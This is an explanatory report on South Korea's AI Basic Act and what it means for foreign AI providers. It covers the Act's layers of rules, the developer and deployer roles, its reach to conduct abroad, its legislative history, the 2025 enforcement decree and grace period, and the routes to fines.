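# South Korea's AI Basic Act and foreign AI providers

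## What the law regulates and how foreign AI reaches Korean customers

South Korea's AI Basic Act (in full, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies across all industries. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explains in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026).

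The Act both promotes and regulates AI, but more of its articles deal with promotion. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists seventeen articles on building up the industry, covering subjects such as training data, data centres, start-ups and help with the cost of using AI. Articles 31 to 36 contain nearly all of the obligations on companies. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, credits Korea with being the first country to combine a national strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework in one statute, but finds the regulatory part blunt enough to endanger the rest. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article by a professor at Seoul National University, judges the sanctions more lenient than those in the European Union's AI Act. The highest administrative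 fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026 during which it will generally not impose fines.

### Four layers of rules

Providers cannot learn what they have to do from the Act alone. It leaves thresholds, procedures and methods to a presidential enforcement decree, ministerial rules called notices (*gosi* in Korean), and ministry guidelines on how to comply.

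The labelling rules show how the Act, the decree and the ministry's guideline fit together. Article 31 of the Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI. For ordinary output, Article 23 of the decree lets them choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only machines can read. The ministry's transparency guideline adds details such as where a logo can appear in a chat window.

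The Act and the decree are legally binding. A notice is also binding, as long as it stays within what the Act or the decree delegated to the ministry. The five guidelines, which cover transparency, safety, deciding whether a system is high-impact, the duties of high-impact operators, and impact assessment, are not binding. Some English commentary blurs this distinction. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes both the decree and the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding, which is right only for the guidelines. The law firm Baker Botts correctly says that the decree gives legal force to concepts that the Act merely sketches.

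The guidelines probably matter more than their status suggests, because the ministry that wrote them also decides whom to investigate. Park argues that the ministry used the lower-level rules to change whom the Act covers and whom it protects, without asking the National Assembly to amend it. If Park is right, a company could follow a guideline exactly and a court could still read the statute differently. Companies also had little time to study the final wording. According to Park, the decree came out on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, and the guidelines came out the day it took effect.

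### Developers, deployers, users and affected persons

The duties fall on "AI business operators". The term takes in companies, organisations, individuals and also public bodies, and it has two branches.

A developer develops AI and provides it to others. Shin & Kim's examples are OpenAI with ChatGPT and the Korean search company Naver with its HyperCLOVA model. A deployer offers a product or service that uses a developer's AI. Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models, is probably a deployer. The Korean word for deployer translates literally as "AI-using business operator", so English texts sometimes make deployers sound like users. Unlike deployers, users have no duties under the Act.

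A user is a person or organisation that receives an AI product or service, such as a YouTuber who makes clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the English version of the definitions hosted by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, an affected person is someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. A job applicant is an affected person if the employer sorts applications with AI, even if the applicant never uses the software.

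The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI gives a film example, which Shin & Kim reproduce. The company that develops AI for altering faces is a developer, and the company that turns it into a service for making actors look younger is a deployer. The studio that buys the service is a user, so the Act doesn't require it to tell the audience anything. The streaming platform and its subscribers have no role under the Act.

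One company can hold several roles at once. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a firm that builds its own generative model and also uses it to screen loan applications. The firm is a developer and a deployer, and it must meet the obligations for both generative and high-impact AI.

The Act protects affected persons less than its definition of them might suggest. Park points out that the duties to give notice, label output and set up protection measures are all owed to users, and that only the impact assessment covers affected persons. The ministry's rules also count deployers as users, so a bank that buys a model can be a party the developer must protect. Park considers this a mistake, because a bank can protect itself by contract and a rejected borrower cannot. The objection seems sound on the wording, but how much it matters depends on how the ministry divides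 the work between a model's developer and the company that builds on it.

### Three kinds of AI

An operator's duties depend on the kind of AI it provides. Generative AI creates text, sounds, images, videos or other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data, according to the translation in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. High-impact AI works in a field the Act lists, such as energy supply, hiring or lending, and may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. High-performance AI covers the most heavily trained models, starting at 10^26 computing operations, and its operators have safety duties.

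A service can belong to more than one of the three kinds. A chatbot that drafts advertising copy is generative AI, and if a lender uses the same model to decide who gets a loan, that service is also high-impact. An operator whose product belongs to none of the three must still check before launch whether the product might be high-impact, but it has few other duties under the Act.

### The authorities a foreign provider meets

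The ministry writes the notices and guidelines, confirms on request whether a system is high-impact, and can investigate, order corrections and impose fines. The Korea Software Industry Association runs a help desk for companies' questions, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of the country's former telecoms regulator. Park compares it with the US Federal Communications Commission and thinks this history explains why the Act protects users much as telecoms law protects subscribers. Park writes as an insider, with a position in the Global Cooperation Division of the National AI Strategy Committee, which has told the ministry to revise the Act.

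That committee is a presidential council. English pages also call it the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026) lists it as the National AI Committee. It started work on 8 September 2025 with eight divisions. In February 2026 the committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) and the ministry published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an action plan that is also the government's basic plan for AI for 2026 to 2028. The committee does not supervise companies. Foreign providers will notice it mainly when it pushes the ministry to change the rules.

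Three other authorities apply their own laws. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the privacy statute, which applies alongside the AI Basic Act. Shin & Kim describe a service that transforms content uploaded by users. Its operator has to work out how to label the result under the AI Basic Act, find a legal basis for processing any personal data in the upload, and fit the AI label and the privacy notice on one screen. The Financial Services Commission sets the conditions on which banks and insurers can bring in outside technology, which affects any company selling them a model. The National Intelligence Service checks the security of technology that public bodies buy. Copyright and competition law also affect AI, as Choi, Ko and colleagues note in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*.

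### Three routes into the market

Some foreign developers offer services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to Korean consumers directly from abroad. Because no Korean company acts as an intermediary, the developer itself has to notify users that the service runs on generative AI and label its output. The International Trade Administration tells US firms to treat Korean-language notices and output labels as operational requirements and to settle them before launch.

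Developers also sell Korean companies access to their models, either through a programming interface (a connection that lets the customer's software send requests to the model) or through a cloud provider. The customer's legal role then depends on how it uses the model. A manufacturer whose staff summarise documents with it is a user, while a shop that uses it to run a customer-service chatbot is a deployer. The shop must inform shoppers, because Article 31 places the notice and labelling duties on the operator that ultimately provides the service to the user.

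In other cases a Korean firm resells the foreign model or builds it into a product under its own brand. The foreign developer may then have no contact with the people who use its model and no control over what they see on screen. This route is especially important in Korea because local platforms dominate search and messaging, and a foreign developer that wants its model in their products has to go through them. According to Park, Naver had 63 percent of search in 2025 and Google had 30 percent, while the messaging company Kakao accounted for 97 percent of the time Koreans spend in mobile messengers.

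Several large foreign developers also have or plan offices in Korea. Google and Microsoft have had Korean subsidiaries for many years. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, and Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would open one in early 2026. An office matters legally because the duty to appoint a domestic representative can apply only to foreign operators without an address or place of business in Korea.

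### Use and sales in 2026

Foreign services dominate the Korean market for AI assistants. The tracking firm WiseApp estimated that 30.75 million of Korea's 51.39 million smartphone users used at least one of the ten leading generative AI apps in September 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). The only plainly Korean apps among the ten were A., the phone company SK Telecom's assistant (1.1 million users), and Wrtn (380,000). Together they accounted for about 3 percent of the ten apps' combined user counts.

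A rival tracker, Mobile Index, publishes lower numbers. It put ChatGPT at 18.76 million monthly users in October, up 43.8 percent from a year earlier (Nam, *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*, 2026). Claude had about 2.1 million, fifteen times as many as a year earlier (이, *챗GPT, 한국서 1800만명 넘게 쓴다…이용시간도 2배 급증*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). A later article, *앤트로픽, 韓 AI 유료 시장서 두각…카드 결제액 오픈AI 1.5배* (이, 2026), reports Mobile Index's estimates of what Koreans pay each company by credit and debit card.

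| Service | Monthly app users, WiseApp, September 2026 | Monthly app users, Mobile Index, October 2026 | Card payments to the company, Mobile Index, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 24.7 million | 18.76 million | 70.9 billion won |
| Gemini (Google) | 9.87 million | – | – |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.04 million | about 2.1 million | 108.6 billion won |

The two sets of user numbers come from trackers that make separate estimates, which differ by almost a factor of two for Claude, so they do not show a fall from September to October. Neither tracker counts people who use AI only in a web browser, so both miss much office use. Mobile Index says it probably also misses some Gemini use, because people can open Gemini inside the general Google app.

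The order is reversed for payments. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in March 2026, and in October it took in roughly $72 million to OpenAI's $47 million, from fewer paying customers (684,000 against 788,000). The average payer spent 159,000 won on Anthropic that month and 90,000 won on OpenAI. Both averages are far above what people report in surveys. In one covered by Edaily's *“생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026), about a quarter of respondents paid for AI, spending an average of 36,000 won a month. The most likely explanation is business spending, because the card data include company cards, and one company card can pay for many employees. Claude's usage pattern also suggests business use, since its daily app users drop by 18 percent at weekends, twice the drop for ChatGPT.

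Mobile Index estimates these figures from a sample of 20 to 23 percent of Korean card payments. By these estimates, the maximum fine under the Act equals about twelve minutes of Anthropic's card sales in October. The true sales are surely higher, since the data exclude cash, mobile wallets and every other way of paying. They also exclude purchases by large companies that buy model access under contract and pay by bank transfer, and most of what Korean resellers pay the developers whose models they carry.

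## 2020 to January 2025: many bills become one law

### "Permit first, regulate later"

Members of the National Assembly began proposing general AI laws in July 2020, according to the ministry's announcement of the final vote. English accounts often start later. The Future of Privacy Forum starts with a 2021 bill, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* starts with one from December 2022. None of the early bills became law, but on 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved a text that combined several of them.

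That text included the principle "permit first, regulate later". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, developers would not have needed advance government approval. The state would have stepped in only once problems appeared. The bill also provided for a national AI plan, an AI committee and ethical principles, all of which are in the Act today.

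Civil society groups campaigned against the bill. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), writing for two Korean digital-rights groups in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, cite the minutes to argue that the subcommittee passed it without seriously debating the main issues. They also object that the bill promoted the industry without making companies responsible for any risks. Korea had already seen such risks when the chatbot Lee Ruda produced hate speech and violated people's privacy, and when an immigration project at Incheon Airport gave facial recognition data to AI developers without the consent of the people concerned.

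The National Human Rights Commission took a similar view. On 21 August 2023 it recommended that the Assembly remove the principle and add safeguards against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry was effectively steering the bill. The ministry later dropped the principle but did not add the responsibilities the critics wanted. It then pressed for a vote around the Seoul AI Summit of May 2024, but the Assembly's term ended on 29 May without a vote and the bill lapsed.

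Dropping the principle probably changed less than either side expected. The Act that passed has no approval step, so a foreign developer can launch a service in Korea without permission. Under Article 33, an operator checks for itself whether its product is high-impact and can choose to ask the ministry to confirm the answer. However, the deletion removed a general presumption that companies could have cited against later restrictions.

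### The merger and the vote

The new Assembly started over in June 2024. Every member of the People Power Party, which then held the presidency, signed a bill by Jung Jeom-sik that largely repeated the old text without the disputed principle. Shin & Kim list nineteen bills that the committee eventually merged: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, though the Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty in total. Both camps had bills in the merged text, which helps explain the lopsided final vote. Chang and colleagues add that the bills were much alike and mostly favoured deregulation.

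The committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024. Its subcommittee agreed on a merged text in only two meetings and passed it on 21 November, together with a bill to abolish the law on mobile phone subsidies. The full committee approved the text on 26 November, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports disagreement in the Judiciary Committee over the law's scope, copyright in AI data and a newly added clause on fact-finding investigations. The ministry replied that follow-up legislation could address these issues before the committee passed the bill.

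By then Korea was in a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him. The AI bill still went ahead, with overwhelming bipartisan support according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. On 26 December, 264 of the 300 members were present; 260 voted for the bill, one voted against it and three abstained, according to ZDNet Korea. After the vote, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, promised to move quickly on the lower-level rules (Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*).

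The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, so some English pages date its passage to that month. Companies then had a year to prepare.

The critics had won some changes. Chang and colleagues say the final text improved on the ruling party's bill in several ways. It defines affected persons and lets them file complaints, and it counts the assessment of school pupils as a high-impact use. It also strengthens the labelling rules for generative AI, including deepfakes, and gives the ministry the power to investigate violations and order corrections.

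### How much of the Act is promotion

The law's Korean title uses the word *gibonbeop*, which translators render as either "basic act" or "framework act", so both English names refer to the same statute. The aims in Article 1 include protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, according to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

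The Act had 43 articles when it passed, in six chapters:

| Chapter | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope |
| II | 6–12 | National AI plan, presidential committee, policy centre, safety institute |
| III | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled staff, clusters, data centres |
| IV | 27–36 | Ethics and voluntary certification (27–30), then the duties of operators (31–36) |
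| V | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, delegation, investigations |
| VI | 42–43 | Penalties and administrative fines |

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that lawmakers often say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry. The article count supports that figure only if everything outside the six articles with duties for operators counts as promotion. Those six make up 14 percent of the Act, and the other 86 percent includes the definitions, investigations and fines. Chapter III, which covers promotion itself, has fourteen articles, about a third of the Act. An amendment of January 2026 added three more, on the cost of using AI and on research institutes.

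The Act's promotion articles also have less legal force than most of the duties it places on operators. Most of the promotion articles permit the government to fund or organise something, but they don't entitle companies to the money. Operators, by contrast, must inform users and label AI output (Article 31), manage the risks of systems trained with the most computing power (32), check whether a product is high-impact (33) and take precautions if it is (34). Certain foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea (36). Article 35 is weaker, since it only requires operators of high-impact AI to "endeavour" to assess the AI's effect on basic rights.

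Article 8, in Chapter II, can change what companies have to do later. When the presidential committee recommends changing a law or system, the responsible ministry must draw up a plan for the improvement. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove this power, because a central committee knows less about medical or financial AI than the ministries that regulate those fields. It also criticises parts of the promotion chapter, such as the priority for small firms in Article 17, which it thinks will hold back companies that need scale to compete abroad.

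ITIF's complaint about the definition of an AI system matters more to foreign sellers. The Act covers systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy and adaptability. ITIF argues that this could cover ordinary software, even a statistical model in a spreadsheet. It wants to limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user. The broad definition has little effect on most products, since a simple forecasting tool is neither generative nor trained with a large amount of computing power. But in a field such as lending, a fairly simple scoring program might count as high-impact AI.

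### Article 4: services from abroad

Article 4 settles which conduct the Act covers. Its first paragraph deals with conduct abroad, and its second excludes certain AI for defence and national security. Together with the definitions in Article 2, this gives a foreign company four things to check:

1. Is it an AI business operator, either as a developer or as a deployer? If not, it has no duties under Articles 31 to 36.
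2. Does the conduct take place in Korea? If so, the Act applies.
3. If the conduct takes place abroad, does it affect either the Korean market or users in Korea? One of the two is enough.
4. Is the AI solely for defence or national security, and does the enforcement decree specify it as excluded? If so, the Act does not apply.

For example, a small Canadian company might run an image generator on servers in the United States, with an English-only website and no office or staff in Korea. Anyone can sign up, and a few hundred people in Korea have done so. The Act applies because the company provides AI to others, which makes it an operator, and its conduct abroad affects users in Korea. Server location, offices and website language are not part of the test. The company has to tell its Korean users that the service runs on generative AI and label the images. It probably does not need a representative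 in Korea, since that duty mainly concerns much larger companies.

Lawyers and officials who advise foreign companies read Article 4 the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the Act binds foreign providers with no physical presence in Korea. The law firm Cooley says an effect on users or markets in Korea is enough for the Act to apply. The International Trade Administration warns US companies that the Act can apply to them if they serve Korean users from abroad without a local entity.

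Article 4 sets no minimum number of users, so on a literal reading a single Korean customer would be enough. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the Canadian company blocks sign-ups from Korea, because the company would then have no Korean users and the Act could apply only through an effect on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that even an indirect effect might count, for example through AI-driven analytics, and that the Act may therefore reach further than the EU AI Act, since it could apply even if no one places a system on the Korean market. But the EU law also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, which narrows the difference.

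The broad reading could extend the law even to a London firm that sells AI forecasts of Korean share prices to London investors. The firm's product may well move the Korean market, but everyone it would have to notify is in London, and the ministry seems very unlikely to pursue it.

Article 4 also leaves a gap, because it mentions users and the market but not affected persons. If a recruiter in Singapore uses AI to turn down an applicant in Seoul, the applicant is affected without being a user. The ministry would have to argue that the rejection affected the Korean market, perhaps the labour market.

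Even where the Act clearly applies, the ministry may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Korea.

### The defence exclusion

Article 4's exclusion of defence and security AI entered the text late. According to Chang and colleagues, the committee added it at the request of the National Intelligence Service. They call it a "toxic provision" because the agency has a long history of human rights violations and the military had just taken part in the martial law attempt. The government and the Assembly answered that separate legislation should regulate these systems. Chang and colleagues object that it was uncertain when such laws would come, and that the Act could have covered the systems and still left room for special laws.

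The exclusion applies only to AI that is solely for defence or security, so a company that supplies the same model to the armed forces and to the public cannot rely on it for its public service. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a general-purpose model that a company adapts for the military alone, because English versions of the clause differ. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the excluded AI as developed and deployed exclusively for defence or security, which would not cover a model that began as a commercial product. NYCU's version has "developed or used solely", which could cover it. In both versions, the decree must also specify the AI. Cooley's note treats national security and designation by decree as two separate exceptions, which makes the exclusion look wider than it is.

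### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Korea was the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to pass a general AI law. Under both laws, duties increase with risk, but the Korean law is much lighter. The table is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

| | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | Eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
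| Where the heavier duties apply | Ten listed fields, plus any that the decree adds | Certain regulated products and their safety components, plus eight listed areas |
| Duties for these systems | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records | Similar duties, plus rules on data quality, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| General-purpose models | No separate category; safety duties above a computing threshold | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content; more for models with systemic risk |
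| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $21,000) | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

Because the Act lacks the EU's bans, companies can sell some products in Korea that they cannot sell in the EU. For example, a system that reads employees' emotions is illegal in EU workplaces, but a foreign vendor may sell it in Korea. Chang and colleagues find it unclear whether emotion recognition counts as high-impact AI under the Act. It probably does if an employer uses it to decide whom to hire, because the Act lists employment decisions. The vendor would then have to manage the system's risks but could still sell it.

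The gap in fines is just as wide. The EU's maximum fixed fine is about 2,000 times Korea's, before any calculation based on turnover. Korea is also slower to impose fines. Chang and colleagues point out that an operator isn't fined simply for neglecting its high-impact duties under Article 34. The ministry must first order it to correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

A company that already follows the EU rules will have done much of the work needed to comply in Korea, but it cannot assume that its legal role will be the same. Cooley warns that the Korean categories of developer and deployer do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer". An EU provider or deployer could be either a developer or a deployer under Korean law.

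Opinions on this lighter design differ. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025), an article on AI and social security, describes the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. ITIF considers even this too much regulation. It would replace mandatory labels with voluntary standards for tracing the origin of content, and the paperwork for high-impact AI with performance tests. Korean civil society groups want the law to be stricter.

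### No bans and few rights for affected persons

The groups had asked the Assembly to prohibit some uses of AI. According to Chang and colleagues, the government refused because only the EU had such bans and because they could hold back the industry. These reasons concern competitiveness and don't explain why Korea would need, for example, social scoring. Chang and colleagues also describe Korean police projects for crime prediction, real-time analysis of behaviour and automated tracking. The EU restricts some practices of this kind, but the AI Basic Act does not prohibit foreign companies from supplying the technology for them.

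Other Korean laws do forbid some uses of AI. Lee notes that a 2024 amendment bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and that making sexual deepfakes to distribute them carries up to five years in prison. The criticism is therefore strongest for practices that no other law addresses.

The second complaint concerns people who are affected by AI without using it. Article 3 gives these "affected persons" a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons for an AI decision, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. They can also report violations to the ministry. But Article 3 states general principles, and the Act gives them no specific remedy, such as a way to contest the decision. By contrast, the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the company or public body that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them.

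Lee's example of the problem is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Under the AI Basic Act, xAI would have to label the image and could be fined if it didn't, but neither the label nor the fine would benefit the victim, who is the person in the photograph and not the user.

Privacy law fills part of the gap. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. If a bank's software rejects a borrower without human involvement, the borrower can use this right. It does not apply if an employee approves the software's recommendation, even after only a brief review, or to decisions that a public authority issues automatically under administrative law.

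The civil society groups also wrote their own complete bill, which included procedures for redress. Democratic Party member Kim Nam-geun presented it to the Assembly as a petition on 3 December 2024, a week after the science and ICT committee had approved the merged text and hours before Yoon declared martial law.

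## 2025: the decree, light enforcement and the trade dispute

### A late decree

The Act left many details to the enforcement decree, including limits on the ministry's power to investigate companies. That power, in Article 40, was added to the bill late. The ministry proposed it at the subcommittee meeting of 21 November 2024, and lawmakers dealt with it the same day, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*.

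Industry soon objected. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, speakers including Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, criticised the Act's regulatory parts. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports calls for a grace period of two to three years and for a decree that clearly defined whom the rules covered. By April the government was considering using the decree to soften Article 40. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* attributes this to concern that a single investigation could cripple an AI start-up.

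The government planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that date. The first draft appeared on 8 September, under a new president, Lee Jae-myung. The ministry presented it to the National AI Strategy Committee on the committee's first day and promised "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. On 17 September the ministry published the rest of the package, two draft notices and five draft guidelines, and explained it to the press. The guidelines alone ran to 400 pages, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a Washington trade group whose members include Google and Amazon.

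The draft decree required little beyond the Act. For example, the Act allowed the decree to add fields to the list of high-impact uses, but the ministry added none. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min, a privacy lawyer, took this as a sign that the ministry did not want to supervise more than it had to. Min expected any serious oversight of AI in Korea to come from the privacy regulator.

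The formal comment period opened on 12 November, a month later than planned. In a press release that day, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had consulted other regulators to avoid duplication. An operator of high-impact AI that takes the same or similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met its duties under the AI Basic Act.

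Some changes made the draft stricter. The September version had allowed companies to mark AI output in a form that only machines can read. The November version required companies using such a mark to also tell people at least once that AI generated the output. Software companies asked the ministry to restore the September wording.

Other critics wanted much more regulation. The National Human Rights Commission called for substantial changes to the draft, and the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, from Korean civil society groups, urged the government to accept the commission's recommendations. A headline in the business daily Hankyung summed up the two camps' criticisms as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness" (Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

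Comments closed on 22 December. Two days later the ministry announced that it would keep the draft with only minor amendments. That left little time to consider the last submissions, although many of the arguments had already been made in the autumn. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists the five subjects that drew the most comments: the definition of AI business operators, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties that come with high-impact AI. The ministry promised to address as many of the main points as it could in the notices and guidelines, which companies could continue to comment on until 21 January 2026.

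### Suspend the duties or only the fines?

In its September plans, the ministry offered companies a grace period of at least one year without fines. Several industry groups wanted the ministry to suspend the duties as well. CCIA asked for an enforcement moratorium of at least six months, preferably a year. The Business Software Alliance, an international group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and SAP, made the fullest case and asked the ministry to suspend all of Articles 31 to 36 (BSA, 2025).

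BSA argued that a company has to obey a rule from the day it takes effect, even if it won't be fined for a breach. During the grace period, the ministry could still demand documents from a company it suspected of a violation, inspect its premises and order it to change its product. These measures cost companies money and can expose confidential information and damage their reputations. BSA also pointed out that companies would have less than a month between the end of the comment period and the start of the Act to set up compliance programmes for rules they had not seen in final form. It added that the European Commission had just proposed postponing the EU's own rules for high-risk AI.

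The ministry thought the grace period already gave companies most of what they wanted. In its September planning document, it predicted that the grace period would have practically the same effect as suspending the regulation. BSA cited this prediction and argued that it was wrong. Min cited it as evidence that the ministry was removing the law's substance.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that on 24 December the ministry rejected the calls for suspension and promised flexible enforcement instead. The ministry could hardly have agreed to BSA's request on its own authority, because the Act sets the starting date and a decree cannot override an act. The National Assembly would have had to change the date. The Assembly did amend the Act shortly before it took effect, but only to add articles on promotion.

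BSA had more success with its point about investigations. At the briefing on 17 September, the ministry said investigations and corrective orders would remain possible during the grace period, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Start-ups disliked this as much as the large software companies did. On 29 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Assembly he was considering a grace period for investigations too, after Hwang Jeong-a of the ruling Democratic Party urged him to relax the rules (Asia Business Daily). By 21 January 2026, the ministry was promising to investigate only in exceptional cases, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act*.

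The companies lost the argument over suspension but got much of its practical benefit. The grace period is the ministry's promise about how it will use its powers, and the Act contains no such exemption. A foreign provider that ignores the rules is still breaking the law, and a Korean customer can still require compliance in a contract. The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, reminds companies that the government has postponed the sanctions but left the duties in place.

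### From complaint to fine

The Act has two routes to a fine. The longer one begins when the ministry finds or suspects a violation, or when someone reports one. Under Article 40, the ministry can demand documents from the company and send officials to its offices to examine records. If the investigation confirms a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. On this route, a company faces a fine only if it disobeys the order, and Article 43 caps the fine at 30 million won.

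Suppose a foreign video generator produces realistic clips of Korean politicians without any label, and a viewer complains. The ministry asks the provider about its labelling, concludes that it has none, and orders it to start labelling its output. If the provider complies, the case ends without a fine, even if people have already shared many unlabelled clips.

The ministry can fine a company without first issuing an order for two breaches: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative when the Act requires one. The table combines the Act's rules on fines with BSA's list of the provisions the ministry can investigate under Article 40.

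| Breach | Article | When the ministry can impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | 31(1) | Directly |
| Not appointing a required domestic representative | 36(1) | Directly |
| Not labelling AI output, including deepfakes | 31(2), 31(3) | After the company ignores an order |
| Not managing the risks of high-performance AI, or not reporting the results | 32(1), 32(2) | After the company ignores an order |
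| Neglecting the duties for high-impact AI | 34(1) | After the company ignores an order |
| Not checking before launch whether a product is high-impact | 33(1) | Never |
| Not assessing a high-impact system's effect on basic rights | 35(1) | Never |

*South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in enforcement between a missing notice and a breach of the high-impact duties. Oddly, a company that omits the notice from its terms of use risks an immediate fine, while a lender that leaves its automated loan decisions without human supervision gets a chance to correct the problem first. This may be because a missing notice is easy to prove. Whether a risk management plan is good enough is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense for the ministry to tell the company what to fix before punishing it.

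Article 43 lets the ministry fine a company for failing to give notice, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order, but not simply for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. This weakens the ministry's investigation power under Article 40 against a provider whose records are all abroad, because the ministry would have to establish the violation from what it can observe in Korea. That is feasible for a missing label but much harder for a failure in a company's internal safety procedures.

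Complying with a ministry order could cost a provider more than the fine for ignoring it. If the only quick way to stop a violation is to switch off a feature in Korea, the lost sales could easily exceed 30 million won, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. But according to the International Trade Administration, a fine for ignoring an order can also oblige a foreign company to appoint a domestic representative, even if it is otherwise too small to need one. Companies that sell to banks and government agencies also have reason to worry about how an order would look to their customers.

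### Exceptions to investigation

Article 31 of the draft decree allowed the ministry not to investigate if it already had enough evidence, or if the complainant had an improper motive, such as private gain or a wish to obstruct officials. The ministry said in September that it would judge both conditions by existing Korean laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions.

Neither exception protects companies much. If the ministry already has the evidence it needs, the company avoids an inspection but may still face the consequences of the violation. The exception for improper complaints should help a company whose competitor reports it to cause trouble. But a complaint can be both self-interested and true, as when a job applicant reports the hiring software that rejected them, and it is unclear whether the ministry would drop such a case. The ministry also decides whether to apply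 either exception, so a company cannot insist on one.

BSA wanted firmer limits, including clear criteria for improper complaints and a way to appeal. It also proposed that the ministry investigate only when it had reasonable grounds to believe a violation had occurred, and that officials need a court's permission to enter a company's premises. The request for reasonable grounds seems fair, since Article 40 lets a complaint alone trigger an investigation. But requiring a warrant for every visit would probably slow the ministry down in the urgent cases for which it now reserves the power.

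### What the grace period still allows

During the grace period, the ministry's policy limits investigations much more than the decree does. The ministry says it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. The International Trade Administration describes the test as "serious social harm". The ministry decides what meets the test, and some of its examples are broad. Sexual deepfakes of real people could count as a human rights violation, but a chatbot that merely fails to identify itself as AI almost certainly would not.

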